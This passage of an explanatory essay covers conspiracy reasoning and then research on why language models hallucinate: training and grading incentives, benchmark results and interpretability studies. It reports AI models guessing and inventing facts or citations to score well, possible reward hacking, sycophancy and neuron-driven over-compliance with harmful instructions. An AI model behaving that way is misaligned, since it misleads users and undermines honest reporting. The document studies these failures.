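Suppose that in one month a factory's safety inspector resigns, its security cameras fail and the local reporter who covers the factory moves away. Each event has a 10% chance of happening in an ordinary month. If the events are unrelated, the probability of all three is 0.1³ = 0.001.

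The rival theory is that the owners are covering up a crime. We assume that they then have a 50% chance of acting in any given month. If they act, all three events happen, and if they don't, each event keeps its usual 10% chance. Under this theory, each event has a probability of 0.55, and all three together have a probability of 0.50. That is about three times the probability if the events were independent (0.55³ = 0.166), because the plot makes them happen together. We also assume that one factory in 100,000 has such a plot. The table gives logarithms to base 10 in brackets.

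| | Coincidence | Plot |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptiveness | 0.001 (−3.0) | 0.166 (−0.8) |
| Co-explanation | 1 (0.0) | 3.0 (+0.5) |
| Prior | 0.99999 (0.0) | 0.00001 (−5.0) |
| Product (or sum of logs) | 0.001 (−3.0) | 0.000005 (−5.3) |

The plot makes the three events 500 times more probable than coincidence does, but the probability of the plot itself is only about 0.5%. Someone who treated the two explanations as equally likely beforehand would put it at 99.8%. Even someone who gives the prior half its proper weight, counting −2.5 instead of −5, will mistakenly find the plot slightly more probable than coincidence (−2.8 against −3.0).

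Wojtowicz and DeDeo propose that conspiracy theorists often give too much weight to how well an explanation connects facts, relative to its simplicity and its fit with background knowledge. Good scientific theories also connect facts, so the mistake is in the weighting. Wojtowicz and DeDeo did not measure anyone's weights, but their proposal fits some evidence that conspiracy believers are more prone to the conjunction fallacy. In the standard example, people read a description of a woman called Linda and judge that she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. "Feminist" connects the facts about Linda better, but every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller, so the longer description cannot be more probable.

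The factory calculation overstates the evidence for a plot because it treats the three events as if they were chosen in advance, when a conspiracy theorist usually chooses them afterwards. If thirty different events would have fitted the story, each with a 10% chance, the probability that at least three of them happen by coincidence is 59%. The events that didn't happen might have counted against the theory, but conspiracy theorists leave them out of the story.

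### Jumping to conclusions

People can also settle on a story too early. Psychologists study this with the beads task, in which participants see beads drawn from one of two hidden jars and guess which jar. Pytlik, Soll and Mehl (2020), in *Thinking Preferences and Conspiracy Belief*, used a version with fish. Pond A had 60 orange fish and 40 blue ones, and pond B had the reverse. Participants saw one fish at a time, all from the same pond, and could name the pond whenever they felt ready.

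After one orange fish, the probability of pond A is 60%. After two, it is 69%. The full sequence of ten fish, eight of them orange, would raise it to 92%. Researchers call a decision after one or two fish "jumping to conclusions", and meta-analyses have found this more often in people with psychosis than in healthy people. How hasty such a decision is depends on the version of the task. With jars that hold 85% and 15% orange beads, two orange beads already give a 97% probability that they came from the mostly orange jar.

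Of the 488 people in the study, 69 jumped to conclusions. They averaged 2.99 out of 5 for conspiracy belief, compared with 2.58 for the others (d = 0.53, a medium-sized difference). Across the whole sample, however, the number of fish people asked for accounted for less than 3% of the variation in belief (r = −0.16). Trust in one's own intuition was a better predictor (r = 0.36). *The tendency to stop collecting information is linked to illusions of causality* reports that people who stop early on a beads task also tend to believe that a useless treatment works.

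People who stop early in the fish task may understand exactly what each fish implies but be satisfied with less evidence. They may also be bored or confused. Pytlik and colleagues ran their study online and made a four-minute video to explain the task, but participants did not have to watch it and nobody checked that they had understood.

### How counter-evidence becomes part of the story

Suppose an inquiry now clears the factory's owners. An inquiry would always clear innocent owners, but it would clear guilty owners only if they had bribed it, and we can assume 5% of guilty owners would do so. The inquiry's finding should therefore lower the odds of a plot from about 1 in 200 to about 1 in 4,000.

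A believer may reply that the owners must have bribed the inquiry. If so, the favourable report is expected and no longer counts against the plot. But the theory now requires both a plot and a bribe, so its prior is twenty times lower and the odds are again 1 in 4,000. Explaining away the report keeps the odds from falling only if believers forget to lower the prior. Wojtowicz and DeDeo note that a conspiracy theory looks simple but needs more and more complexity to account for contrary evidence and the cover-up.

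The reply is sometimes reasonable. If guilty owners would bribe 80% of inquiries, the odds should fall only to 1 in 250. But whatever the rate of bribery, a believer is wrong to count the report as further proof of the plot, because innocent owners are at least as likely to receive a favourable one.

This habit is one of seven traits in the *Conspiracy Theory Handbook*, which Stephan Lewandowsky and John Cook wrote in 2020 for the public. The initials of the traits spell CONSPIR:

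| Trait | Typical reasoning |
|---|---|
| Contradictory | Accepting ideas that cannot all be true |
| Overriding suspicion | Distrusting the official account so much that nothing outside the theory is believable |
| Nefarious intent | Assuming that the plotters always have bad motives |
| Something must be wrong | Distrusting the official account whatever the specific evidence |
| Persecuted victim | Seeing oneself as both a victim of the plotters and a hero who opposes them |
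| Immune to evidence | Treating evidence against the plot as the plotters' work |
| Re-interpreting randomness | Treating small accidents, such as intact windows, as part of the plot |

For *CONSPIRED* (Bates, Glockner and colleagues, 2025), two trained annotators looked for these traits in 59 articles, mostly from a large collection of conspiracy texts. They found overriding suspicion and nefarious intent most often, and contradictions and persecuted victims relatively rarely. Bates and colleagues merged "something must be wrong" with overriding suspicion because the two were hard to distinguish in writing. The traits describe how people argue and do not establish that a theory is false. Some theories, such as those about Watergate, later prove accurate.

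### Can people believe two incompatible conspiracies?

The first trait on the list is also the most disputed. In 2012, Wood, Douglas and Sutton reported that the more people believed Princess Diana had faked her own death, the more they believed that someone had murdered her. They suggested that both ideas fit a broader conviction that the authorities are hiding something. The believer's story would then be consistent in rejecting the official account, even if its details conflict.

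Such a correlation can arise without anyone believing both theories. Suppose 90 people out of 100 rate both at 1 on a five-point scale. Five others rate the murder theory at 4 and the faked-death theory at 2, and the last five do the reverse. The correlation across all 100 people is 0.57.

Van Prooijen and four other researchers found much the same thing in four preregistered studies in 2023. According to the summary in *Conspiratorial contradictions* (Bellingtier, 2023), the correlation was positive overall and among people who accepted the official account, but mostly negative or non-significant among people who rejected it. On average, fewer than 3% of participants endorsed two incompatible theories. Other surveys have found higher rates. *Do COVID-19 Conspiracy Theory Beliefs Form a Monological Belief System?* (Miller, 2020) found that 15% of respondents thought it probably or definitely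 true both that China had released the virus by accident and that the United States had.

In *Still very much dead and alive*, Miani, Cruz and Lewandowsky (2026) reanalysed eight studies with 8,590 participants, including the four from 2023. They argue that counting people who agree with both theories is too crude, because it is reasonable to think your keys might be in the door and might be in the kitchen, as long as the two probabilities add up to no more than 100%. They converted each rating to a probability between 0 and 1 and called a pair incoherent if it summed to more than 1. In their statistical model, the chance of incoherence was 3% for people with the weakest tendency to believe in conspiracies and 91% for those with the strongest.

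The 91% figure depends heavily on how ratings are converted to a scale from 0 to 1. On a five-point scale, "strongly agree" becomes 1 and the second-lowest rating becomes 0.25. Someone who strongly agrees that Diana was murdered and mildly disagrees that she faked her death therefore has a total of 1.25 and counts as incoherent, although few people would say that this person believes both claims.

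The second experiment by Miani and colleagues avoids this problem. They asked 469 Americans to judge the probability of different explanations for invented events. In one story, an eight-year-old skier disappears for three days and then returns home. Participants might judge how likely it was that her father had secretly held her to misuse public funds, and how likely it was that she had escaped from secret forced labour. People more inclined to believe in conspiracies were more likely to give such pairs probabilities totalling more than 100%, and their totals tended to exceed it by more. There was no clear link for pairs of innocent explanations, such as a fall from a cliff and an avalanche. But these people were also more likely to give a claim and its direct denial probabilities that did not add up to 100%, even when the claim was innocent. Miani and colleagues conclude that a conspiratorial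 worldview makes any plot seem more probable, and that believers also check less carefully whether their answers are consistent.

The two camps are partly measuring different things. Outright belief that Diana is both dead and alive seems rare. Believers much more commonly give several incompatible plots probabilities that add up to more than 100%, and the experiment with invented events is better evidence for this than the 91% figure.

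### Motives and group identity

Errors in judging probability do not explain why people suspect one group of plotting and not another. Douglas, Sutton and Cichocka (2017) proposed in *The Psychology of Conspiracy Theories* that three kinds of motive draw people to conspiracy theories: wanting to understand the world, to feel safe and in control, and to think well of themselves and their group.

Biddlestone, Green and colleagues (2024) tested this proposal in *Reasons to Believe*, a meta-analysis of 279 studies with 137,406 participants. All three kinds of motive had small positive correlations with conspiracy belief, at 0.14 for understanding and 0.16 for both safety and social motives. Each accounts for only 2% or 3% of the variation in belief. The correlations were weaker in experiments than in surveys, which is consistent with the poor record of experiments that try to produce conspiracy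 beliefs by making people feel less in control.

Narrower measures predict conspiracy belief better. In a meta-analysis of 170 studies and 158,473 people, Bowes and colleagues found that the strongest predictors included seeing danger and threat, relying on intuition, and being antagonistic or acting superior. Belief that the world is dangerous correlated with conspiracy belief at 0.39. Collective narcissism, a defensive attachment to one's own group that depends on other people's recognition, correlated at 0.34.

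Group identity also affects whom people accuse. *'Sweet poison' and 'mild medicine'* describes studies in which Poles high in collective narcissism more often blamed Russia for the Smolensk plane crash, and Chinese people high in the same trait more often believed conspiracy theories about the United States. In the terms of the factory example, group loyalty and fear raise the prior probability of a plot by a particular enemy, so groups with the same facts about a crash can disagree about whether it was an accident or an attack.

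It is less clear that the beliefs meet these needs. Douglas and colleagues concluded from the little research available that conspiracy theories may be more appealing than satisfying. Lonely people may still find company among fellow believers.

A language model may have none of these motives. It has no country to defend and no loneliness for an online community to relieve. It can still repeat a conspiracy theory because it learns from text written by people who had such motives.

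## Why does training lead language models to guess?

A language model can make false statements without any motive, simply because of how developers train and grade it. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked a DeepSeek model for the birthday of first author Adam Tauman Kalai and told it to answer only if it knew. On three attempts, the model gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because Kalai was born in the autumn.

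The paper, by researchers at OpenAI and Georgia Tech, explains such errors in two steps. Pretraining produces them even if every sentence in the training text is true. Post-training then fails to remove them, because most tests give a lucky guess more credit than "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) revised the argument and tested newer models in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, published in *Nature*.

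### From writing statements to judging them

The first step compares writing with a yes-or-no task. Imagine a pile of statements, half of them true ones drawn from the training text and half of them falsehoods picked at random. The task is to label each statement as valid or as an error. Any language model can serve as the labeller, because it assigns a probability to every statement, and we can label as valid the ones above a cut-off. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model that labels badly must also write falsehoods:

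err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

- err is the probability that a text the model writes contains an error.
- err_iiv is the share of the pile that the model mislabels ("iiv" stands for "is it valid").
- |V| is the number of valid texts, which include "I don't know", and |E| is the number of plausible but false ones. The cut-off is a probability of 1/|E|.
- δ measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to the texts above the cut-off and the share of the training distribution that those texts make up.

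Suppose the statements are about the birthdays of 100 people, who come up equally often, and the model has learned 80 of the dates. There are 100 true statements and 36,400 false ones, so |V|/|E| is about 0.003. For each of the 80 people, the model gives the true statement a probability of 1 in 100. For each of the other 20, it spreads the same 1 in 100 evenly over 365 dates, so each date gets 1 in 36,500, just below the cut-off. The model therefore rejects all the false statements, but also 20 true ones, which make up a tenth of the pile.

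That makes err_iiv 0.10. The 80 statements above the cut-off have a total probability of 80% in both the model and the training distribution, so δ is 0. The bound is 2 × 0.10 − 0.003 − 0, or 19.7%. The model's actual error rate is 19.9%, because it guesses a random date for a fifth of the people and is right once in 365 guesses.

The proof considers the two kinds of labelling mistake separately. A false statement above the cut-off makes up 1/(2|E|) of the pile, but the model writes it with a probability of more than 1/|E|, which is more than twice as much. True statements below the cut-off lead to errors less directly. A well-calibrated model gives the texts below the cut-off about as much total probability as they have in the training distribution. The true ones can take up very little of this, since each has a probability of at most 1/|E|, and the rest goes to false ones.

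A model that wrote "I don't know" for the 20 people would make no errors. It would also put 20% of its probability on a sentence that never occurs in the training text, so δ would be 0.20 and the bound would fall to zero. Pretraining discourages this because the cross-entropy loss on each of these birthdays is about 10.5 if the model spreads its probability evenly over the dates, and far higher if it gives the true date almost no probability. Kalai and colleagues show that whenever δ is not zero, rescaling the model's probabilities would lower the loss. They also cite GPT-4, which was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning.

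### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and colleagues use the same approach to estimate how many errors to expect. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, a base model (one that has only been pretrained) should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

The once-only birthdays are not necessarily the ones the model gets wrong. They indicate how many birthdays are missing from the data altogether, by a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If a fifth of a birdwatcher's sightings are of species seen only once, about a fifth of future sightings will probably be of new species. The full result, which holds with a probability of at least 99%, is:

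err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here sr is the share of training examples that contain a fact appearing only once, N is the number of examples, and min|E_c| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, which is 364 for birthdays. If sr is 20% and the model is well calibrated, the guaranteed minimum error rate is about 19% with a billion examples and about 8% with a million.

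The result assumes that the facts follow no pattern, so nothing the model has learned about other people helps it work out a missing birthday. It doesn't cover the capitals of countries, which appear often in the training data and which models rarely get wrong. It also doesn't explain invented references, one of the best-known kinds of model confabulation. Publications are usually mentioned in many places, so few of them should appear only once in the training data. Kalai and colleagues suggest that these errors come from the models themselves, because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

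A poor model can fail even when it has all the information it needs. Asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. It receives the word as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K rather than as individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly counted one D.

Models also copy falsehoods from their training text, including conspiracy theories, although post-training reduces this. Repeating a conspiracy theory is a different mistake from inventing a birthday that never appeared in the training text.

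### Why tests reward guessing

After pretraining, developers could in principle teach a model to abstain whenever it would otherwise guess. The second step of the argument explains why they have not fully done so. Suppose a test gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −t/(1−t) for a wrong answer, where t is a number between 0 and 1. If a model has a probability p of being right, its expected score from answering is:

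p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

The expected score from answering is above 0 when p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t. Answering therefore raises the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds t. The last column below shows the expected score from an answer with a 60% chance of being right.

| Threshold t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score at 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
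| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 |

The first row shows ordinary right-or-wrong grading. A wrong answer loses no points, so even a guess with a one-in-a-million chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know".

Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten influential benchmarks gave no credit for abstaining. The exception was WildBench, which grades replies to real users on a ten-point scale. On that scale, "I don't know" might earn 3 or 4 points for being unhelpful, while a fair answer with factual errors earns 5 or 6. Developers use such scores to choose their data, methods and models. In reinforcement learning, the score can also be the training signal. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) note in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* that rewarding only correct answers can encourage guessing,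 and they train models with different rewards.

Ranking language models by accuracy can favour the one whose guesses are less reliable, as tests of two OpenAI models show. Kalai and colleagues tested them on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 questions about obscure facts, such as the years in which the Mexican politician Santa Anna was vice president.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
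| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess if unsure | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

In the ordinary test, o4-mini was more accurate than GPT-5-mini but also gave more than three times as many wrong answers. The last row suggests that its higher accuracy didn't come from greater knowledge. When instructed to guess, GPT-5-mini got slightly more questions right than o4-mini did under the same instructions (20.2%).

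In signal detection terms, the instruction lowered GPT-5-mini's criterion for answering. The model answered another 62% of the questions, but only about 9% of these extra answers were right, compared with 43% of its original answers. It had therefore abstained mostly on questions it would have got wrong, which required some ability to distinguish them from questions it would have got right.

### How often models guessed in 2026

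In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues gave the same questions to four leading models of the time. They also tried a simple check, in which the model answers twice, compares the answers, and abstains if they disagree. The percentages below are calculated from average scores with and without a penalty, so they may be off by a point.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Right, with check | Wrong, with check |
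|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 34% | 20% |

The check cut wrong answers substantially in every model, by two thirds or more in three of them. It also lowered accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When each wrong answer was penalized by 1 point, the check raised every model's score.

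Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in the question, which they call an open rubric. With a stated penalty of 1, GPT-5's score without the check rose from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22, so the models did adjust to the penalty, but not enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check and would have done better by never answering. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that fewer than 75% of the answers a model gave were right.

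According to the website Live in the Future, the model-testing company Artificial Analysis recorded 57% accuracy for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on its AA-Omniscience benchmark in April 2026, the highest of any model up to then, along with a "hallucination rate" of 86%. These figures are compatible only if the 86% is a share of the questions the model failed to answer correctly. In that case, GPT-5.5 answered about 37% of all the questions wrongly and left about 6% unanswered.

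This kind of hallucination rate mainly measures how rarely a model abstains. In the February test, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 gave wrong answers to almost the same share of all questions (28% and 30%). But their hallucination rates, calculated the same way as the 86%, would be about 97% and 48%.

### The same rule as for cheap false alarms

Error management theory applies the same threshold rule to people weighing a miss against a false alarm. In a test, abstaining on a question the model would have got right is a miss and forgoes 1 point, while a wrong answer is a false alarm and incurs the penalty. A penalty of 0.1 therefore gives a threshold of 1/11, the same as for a person whom a miss harms ten times as much as a false alarm. Right-or-wrong grading is the extreme case, in which false alarms have no penalty.

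A person who flees from an imaginary predator suffers the consequences of the mistake, but benchmark designers choose a language model's penalties, and the patient suffers the harm from an invented drug dose. Designers could also raise those penalties at any time, while nobody can change how dangerous it is to ignore a predator.

Gradient training also works differently from natural selection. It changes a single model's parameters directly to improve its score, whereas natural selection works over generations, depending on which animals survive and reproduce. When developers compare finished models and keep the one that tops a leaderboard, the process looks more like natural selection, except that the developers choose on purpose.

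Kalai and colleagues compare language models to students, who guess on multiple-choice exams and bluff on written ones. But students also learn outside school that making up an answer, such as someone's birthday, is embarrassing. The researchers argue that models, by contrast, are always taking an exam. Some human exams, including India's JEE and formerly the American SAT, penalize wrong answers and state the penalty in the instructions.

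The likeness covers only the second step of the argument. Pretraining offers no choice between answering and staying silent, and a base model invents birthdays because it imitates the distribution of its training text. Inventing a birthday also differs from seeing a pattern in noise, because it involves no claim that birthdays follow a pattern. The incentive to guess could still apply to patterns. If a test rewarded finding real effects and did not penalize reporting false ones, the best policy would be to report an effect every time.

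Like error management, right-or-wrong grading does not fully explain conviction. It explains why a model names a specific date instead of "sometime in autumn", but a grader might well accept "I think it's 30 September, but I'm not sure". There must be another reason the model leaves out the doubt, such as raters who prefer confident answers.

### Are false answers inevitable?

In *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) accept that tests reward guessing but argue that no change to the tests could end hallucination. One of their proofs lists every possible model and every possible question, then defines the correct answers so that the first model is wrong on the first question, the second model on the second, and so on. Another uses the halting problem, the task of determining whether a given program will ever finish running. Alan Turing proved in 1936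 that no algorithm can do this for every program, so every model that tries must make infinitely many mistakes. They add that a model of finite size cannot store an unlimited number of arbitrary facts.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a web page about the 2025 paper, states that hallucinations are not inevitable because models can abstain. The paper gives a simple counterexample to inevitability, a program that answers a fixed list of questions, uses a calculator for arithmetic, and responds "I don't know" to everything else.

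The two sides define hallucination differently. The first proof by Mohsin and colleagues counts any response other than the correct one as a hallucination, which would include "I don't know", and their halting proof allows only "yes" or "no". Their theorems show that no model can answer every question correctly. OpenAI agrees that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some questions are unanswerable. But the theorems do not show that a model must give a false answer when it cannot give a correct one.

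Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) object more directly in *Incentives or Ontology?*, arguing that a transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, must always produce another token and has no internal basis for deciding when to abstain. In their view, rewards could teach it to write "I don't know", but only as one more pattern of words. They tested a "Licensing Oracle", an external program that checks a model's claims against a structured database and forces the model to abstain when a claim fails the check. They report that it prevented all false answers, and conclude from this that only outside checks can eliminate hallucination.

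The oracle shows that a good external checker works where its database covers the question, but this does not rule out the model having some information about its own reliability. GPT-5-mini's results are evidence that it does. Without that information, it would have been about as accurate on the questions it skipped, had it answered them, as on the ones it answered. The information is far from perfect, since more than half of the answers it gave were wrong.

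### Does the reward cause the guessing?

Guessing has been shown mathematically to maximize a right-or-wrong score, but that doesn't prove today's models guess because of such scoring. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, tested this explanation on twelve versions of openly available models, taken from different stages of training. The 900 questions covered law, science and medicine. Some called for well-known references, some for obscure but real ones, and some for references that did not exist.

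Fabrication rose from 4.8% in the base models to 56.7% after post-training. Explicitly asking for citations raised it further in the post-trained models but not in the base models, a difference of 47.8 percentage points between the two groups. Asking for a longer answer did not have the same effect, so the increase was not simply due to the models writing more.

The low rate in base models can be consistent with the claim that errors begin in pretraining. A base model may respond to a question without citing anything, in which case it cannot invent a citation. The bound applies to models that offer facts about as often as their training text does.

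Naboulsi predicted that post-training would raise fabrication most where it was most tempting, but this pattern did not appear in either the original twelve models or the expanded set of fifteen. A simpler explanation for the results is that post-training teaches models to follow instructions, and a model that tries to supply references it doesn't have will invent some. Naboulsi concludes that reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing what the score was meant to measure, is possible but unproven. A decisive experiment would have to change the reward during training.

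Rewards can also encourage falsehoods in ways that have little to do with guessing. Müller, Steiger and colleagues (2026) point out in *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* that human raters tend to prefer answers that agree with them. Training on their ratings can therefore produce sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user at the expense of accuracy. Penalizing wrong answers on benchmarks would not remove that incentive if developers kept training on the same ratings.

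## What happens inside a model when it makes something up?

GPT-5-mini mostly skipped questions that it would have got wrong, so it must have contained some information that distinguished them from the rest. Researchers can look for that information directly, because they can read and change every number in a model's calculations. A model processes text in a series of layers made up of calculating units called neurons, and a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore train a second network to sort the activity into features, which correspond to recognisable concepts such as basketball or apologising. They can then test whether a feature affects the answer by strengthening or weakening it while the model runs, which is known as steering.

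### How a familiar name switches off "I don't know"

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used this approach on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from the AI company Anthropic. They gave the model the unfinished sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" outside a conversation, and it continued with "Pickleball". When they asked it, in its role as an assistant, which sport Michael Batkin plays, it apologised and said it had no definitive record of such a sports figure.

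They traced the apology back through the model's features. Some features are active in any conversation between a user and an assistant, and these activate a group of "can't answer" features, so declining is the default. The name "Michael Batkin" activates features for unfamiliar names, which activate the "can't answer" group further. Features related to sport push the model towards naming a sport, but the push towards an apology is stronger.

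If the question is which sport Michael Jordan plays, his name activates features for familiar entities and known answers. These suppress the "can't answer" features, and the model replies "Basketball".

This mechanism can fail when a name is familiar but the answer is not. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not write. When asked for a paper by Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher and one of the study's authors, it declined to name one. Several "known answer" features were active for Karpathy, though more weakly than for Jordan, and none were active for Batson.

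Lindsey and colleagues tested this explanation by steering the model:

| Question | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Batkin's sport | Strengthen "known answer" features | Names a seemingly random sport, such as chess |
| Batson's paper | Strengthen "known answer" features | Makes up an answer |
| Karpathy's paper | Weaken "known answer" features | Eventually declines |
| Jordan's sport | Weaken "known answer" features | Sometimes replies with a word such as "Hypothetical" |
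| Jordan's sport | Strengthen "unfamiliar name" features | Does not decline |

The last result is not what the explanation predicts. The changes also had to be large compared with the features' normal activity, and Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism.

Their method gave them a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples come from that quarter. The method traces a simplified copy of the model, so they had to check the results on the original. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) adds that understanding how the model handles even a prompt of a few dozen words takes a few hours of human work. The Karpathy example is therefore good evidence that a familiar name can lead to a made-up answer, but nobody knows what share of made-up answers arise this way.

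### Do other models work the same way?

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) had already reported similar features in Google's Gemma 2 and Meta's Llama 3.1. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They then looked for features that were active almost only for one group. In the smallest Gemma model, one feature responded to unknown entities of all four kinds, including "Michael Joordan", the film "20 Angry Men" and the Beatles song "Turquoise Submarine".

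The researchers steered this model while asking it 100 questions about unknown entities. Strengthening the "unknown" feature made it decline almost every time, and could make it decline even a question about a famous player. Strengthening the "known" feature reduced refusals only slightly. Refusals fell sharply when the researchers altered the model's parameters so that no part of it could produce the "unknown" feature. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama.

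The features came from the base model, yet they controlled refusals in the version trained for conversation. Post-training had probably linked refusal to a recognition signal from pretraining. Strengthening the "unknown" feature also made later parts of the model draw less on the name when retrieving facts, even for known names.

Some models do not decline to answer by default. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) gave 784 questions to Qwen3-1.7B, a small model. It declined 147 and answered 402 wrongly. All 147 refusals concerned events after the model's training data ended. If a question was about an obscure older fact, such as who won the 1968 Oscar for best actor, the model tended to answer anyway.

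Kazei found a feature for the opening words of a refusal, but none of the 32,768 features he searched marked a made-up answer. The features most associated with wrong answers reflected topic and phrasing. One search cannot rule out such a marker, but the result suggests that Qwen answers in the same way whether or not it has the necessary fact. Kazei attributes the difference between models to post-training. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) also found a split among the many models it tested with questions about people and projects. Some often declined to answer, while others always produced a confident biography.

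Whether a model makes up an answer depends on the kind of question as well as the name. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026) asked four models about invented subjects, for example which constellation contains Bolo-03459. The models made up answers more often for kinds of questions where a simple formula could roughly convert their internal representation of a subject into that of the answer (r = 0.58 to 0.84, depending on the model). Such a formula produces an answer for any subject, including one that doesn't exist.

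### Neurons that predict wrong answers

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, looked for individual neurons that are more active when a model is wrong. They asked each model each trivia question ten times, then kept 1,000 questions it always got right and 1,000 it always answered incorrectly rather than declining. This excluded inconsistent answers like the one about sotorasib. They then measured how much each neuron contributed while the model was writing the answer itself, and trained a classifier to predict errors from as few neurons as possible.

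The classifier needed fewer than 0.1% of the neurons in each of six models. The table shows how often it correctly identified an answer as true or made up, compared with one that used the same number of randomly chosen neurons.

| Model | Trivia, selected neurons | Trivia, random neurons | Invented entities, selected neurons | Invented entities, random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 78.4% | 61.7% | 91.1% | 80.9% |
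| Mistral-Small-3.1-24B | 81.0% | 61.1% | 86.6% | 57.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 76.9% | 62.0% | 71.9% | 56.9% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 83.6% | 65.2% | 95.9% | 58.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.1% | 56.1% | 43.1% | 50.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.7% | 68.4% | 96.7% | 69.6% |

The invented-entity questions asked, for example, who manufactures a medicine that does not exist. Predictions based on the selected neurons were accurate for these questions in five models, but in Llama-3.1-8B they were less accurate than predictions based on random neurons. In that model, at least, getting a real fact wrong and inventing a fact about something that doesn't exist seem to involve different activity. In Mistral-7B, even predictions based on random neurons were correct 81% of the time, so the information was not confined to a few neurons.

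Gao and colleagues then multiplied the selected neurons' activity by factors from 0 to 3. Amplifying it generally made the models more likely to accept a false premise in a question, such as that cats have feathers, and to adopt false claims in the text they were given. It also increased sycophancy, with the models more often abandoning a correct answer after the user replied, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" They also became more likely to follow harmful instructions. The effects did not always grow steadily, and in Gemma-3-4B sycophancy rose and then fell.

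The researchers call the common factor "over-compliance", a tendency to satisfy the user at the expense of truth or safety. They also found that the same neurons predicted errors in the base models and changed little during later training. This supports the view that confabulation begins in pretraining, but it complicates the over-compliance explanation, because a base model has not yet learned to serve a user. Perhaps the neurons make the model more likely to continue as if the text so far were correct. That would lead a base model to make up facts, and it would look like compliance in an assistant.

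### Are these neurons special?

*Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, 2026) later confirmed that such neurons predict errors but cast doubt on whether the particular neurons matter. The study repeated the analysis on Gemma 3 4B and MedGemma 4B, a medical version of the same model. It measured prediction by AUROC, the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen wrong answer a higher risk score than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing gives 0.5. For Gemma, the AUROC was 0.81 on trivia, 0.97 on biomedical questions and 0.63 on questions from web searches.

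Across the three sets of questions, the procedure picked 22 neurons in Gemma, and 19 of them correlated strongly (above 0.7) with neurons it had not picked. When several neurons carry nearly the same information, a method that favours short lists keeps one of them and drops the others more or less arbitrarily. A method that spreads the weight among similar neurons ranked at most a quarter of the original selection near the top. No neuron appeared on the lists for all three sets of questions.

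Switching off the selected neurons lowered Gemma's accuracy on trivia from 49.6% to 47.2%. Switching off random neurons in the same layers lowered it to 48.2%, so more than half of this small drop may not be specific to the selected neurons. Cavus and colleagues still regard the effect as evidence that the neurons influence answers, because the difference from the unmodified model was statistically significant.

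Lower accuracy does not necessarily contradict the claim that these neurons promote false answers, because the scoring counted any refusal as incorrect. If switching off the neurons made the model more cautious, it would have withheld some correct answers along with the false ones. General damage to the model would also lower accuracy, and the researchers did not test for that. Gao and colleagues chose how many neurons to select partly to preserve accuracy on trivia when they suppressed them, which may be another reason the results differ.

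### A lax criterion, poor sensitivity or compliance?

The best evidence for separating criterion from sensitivity comes from Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*. They tested ten models on questions with and without answers. Some questions had no answer because, for example, the accompanying passage left out the necessary fact. Just before each model replied, they took the score of the most likely word to start an answer and subtracted the score of the most likely word to start an admission of ignorance. A positive difference predicted that the model would answer and a negative one that it would not, and these predictions were correct 97.6% of the time.

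They next searched for the parts of each model that pushed this difference up or down. In a typical model, about 5% of the parts mattered. Parts that promoted answering tended to come earlier, while those that promoted abstaining mostly acted in the last fifth of the layers. The second and third rows below show the effects of moderately amplifying each group. For d′ and c, answering an unanswerable question counts as a false alarm.

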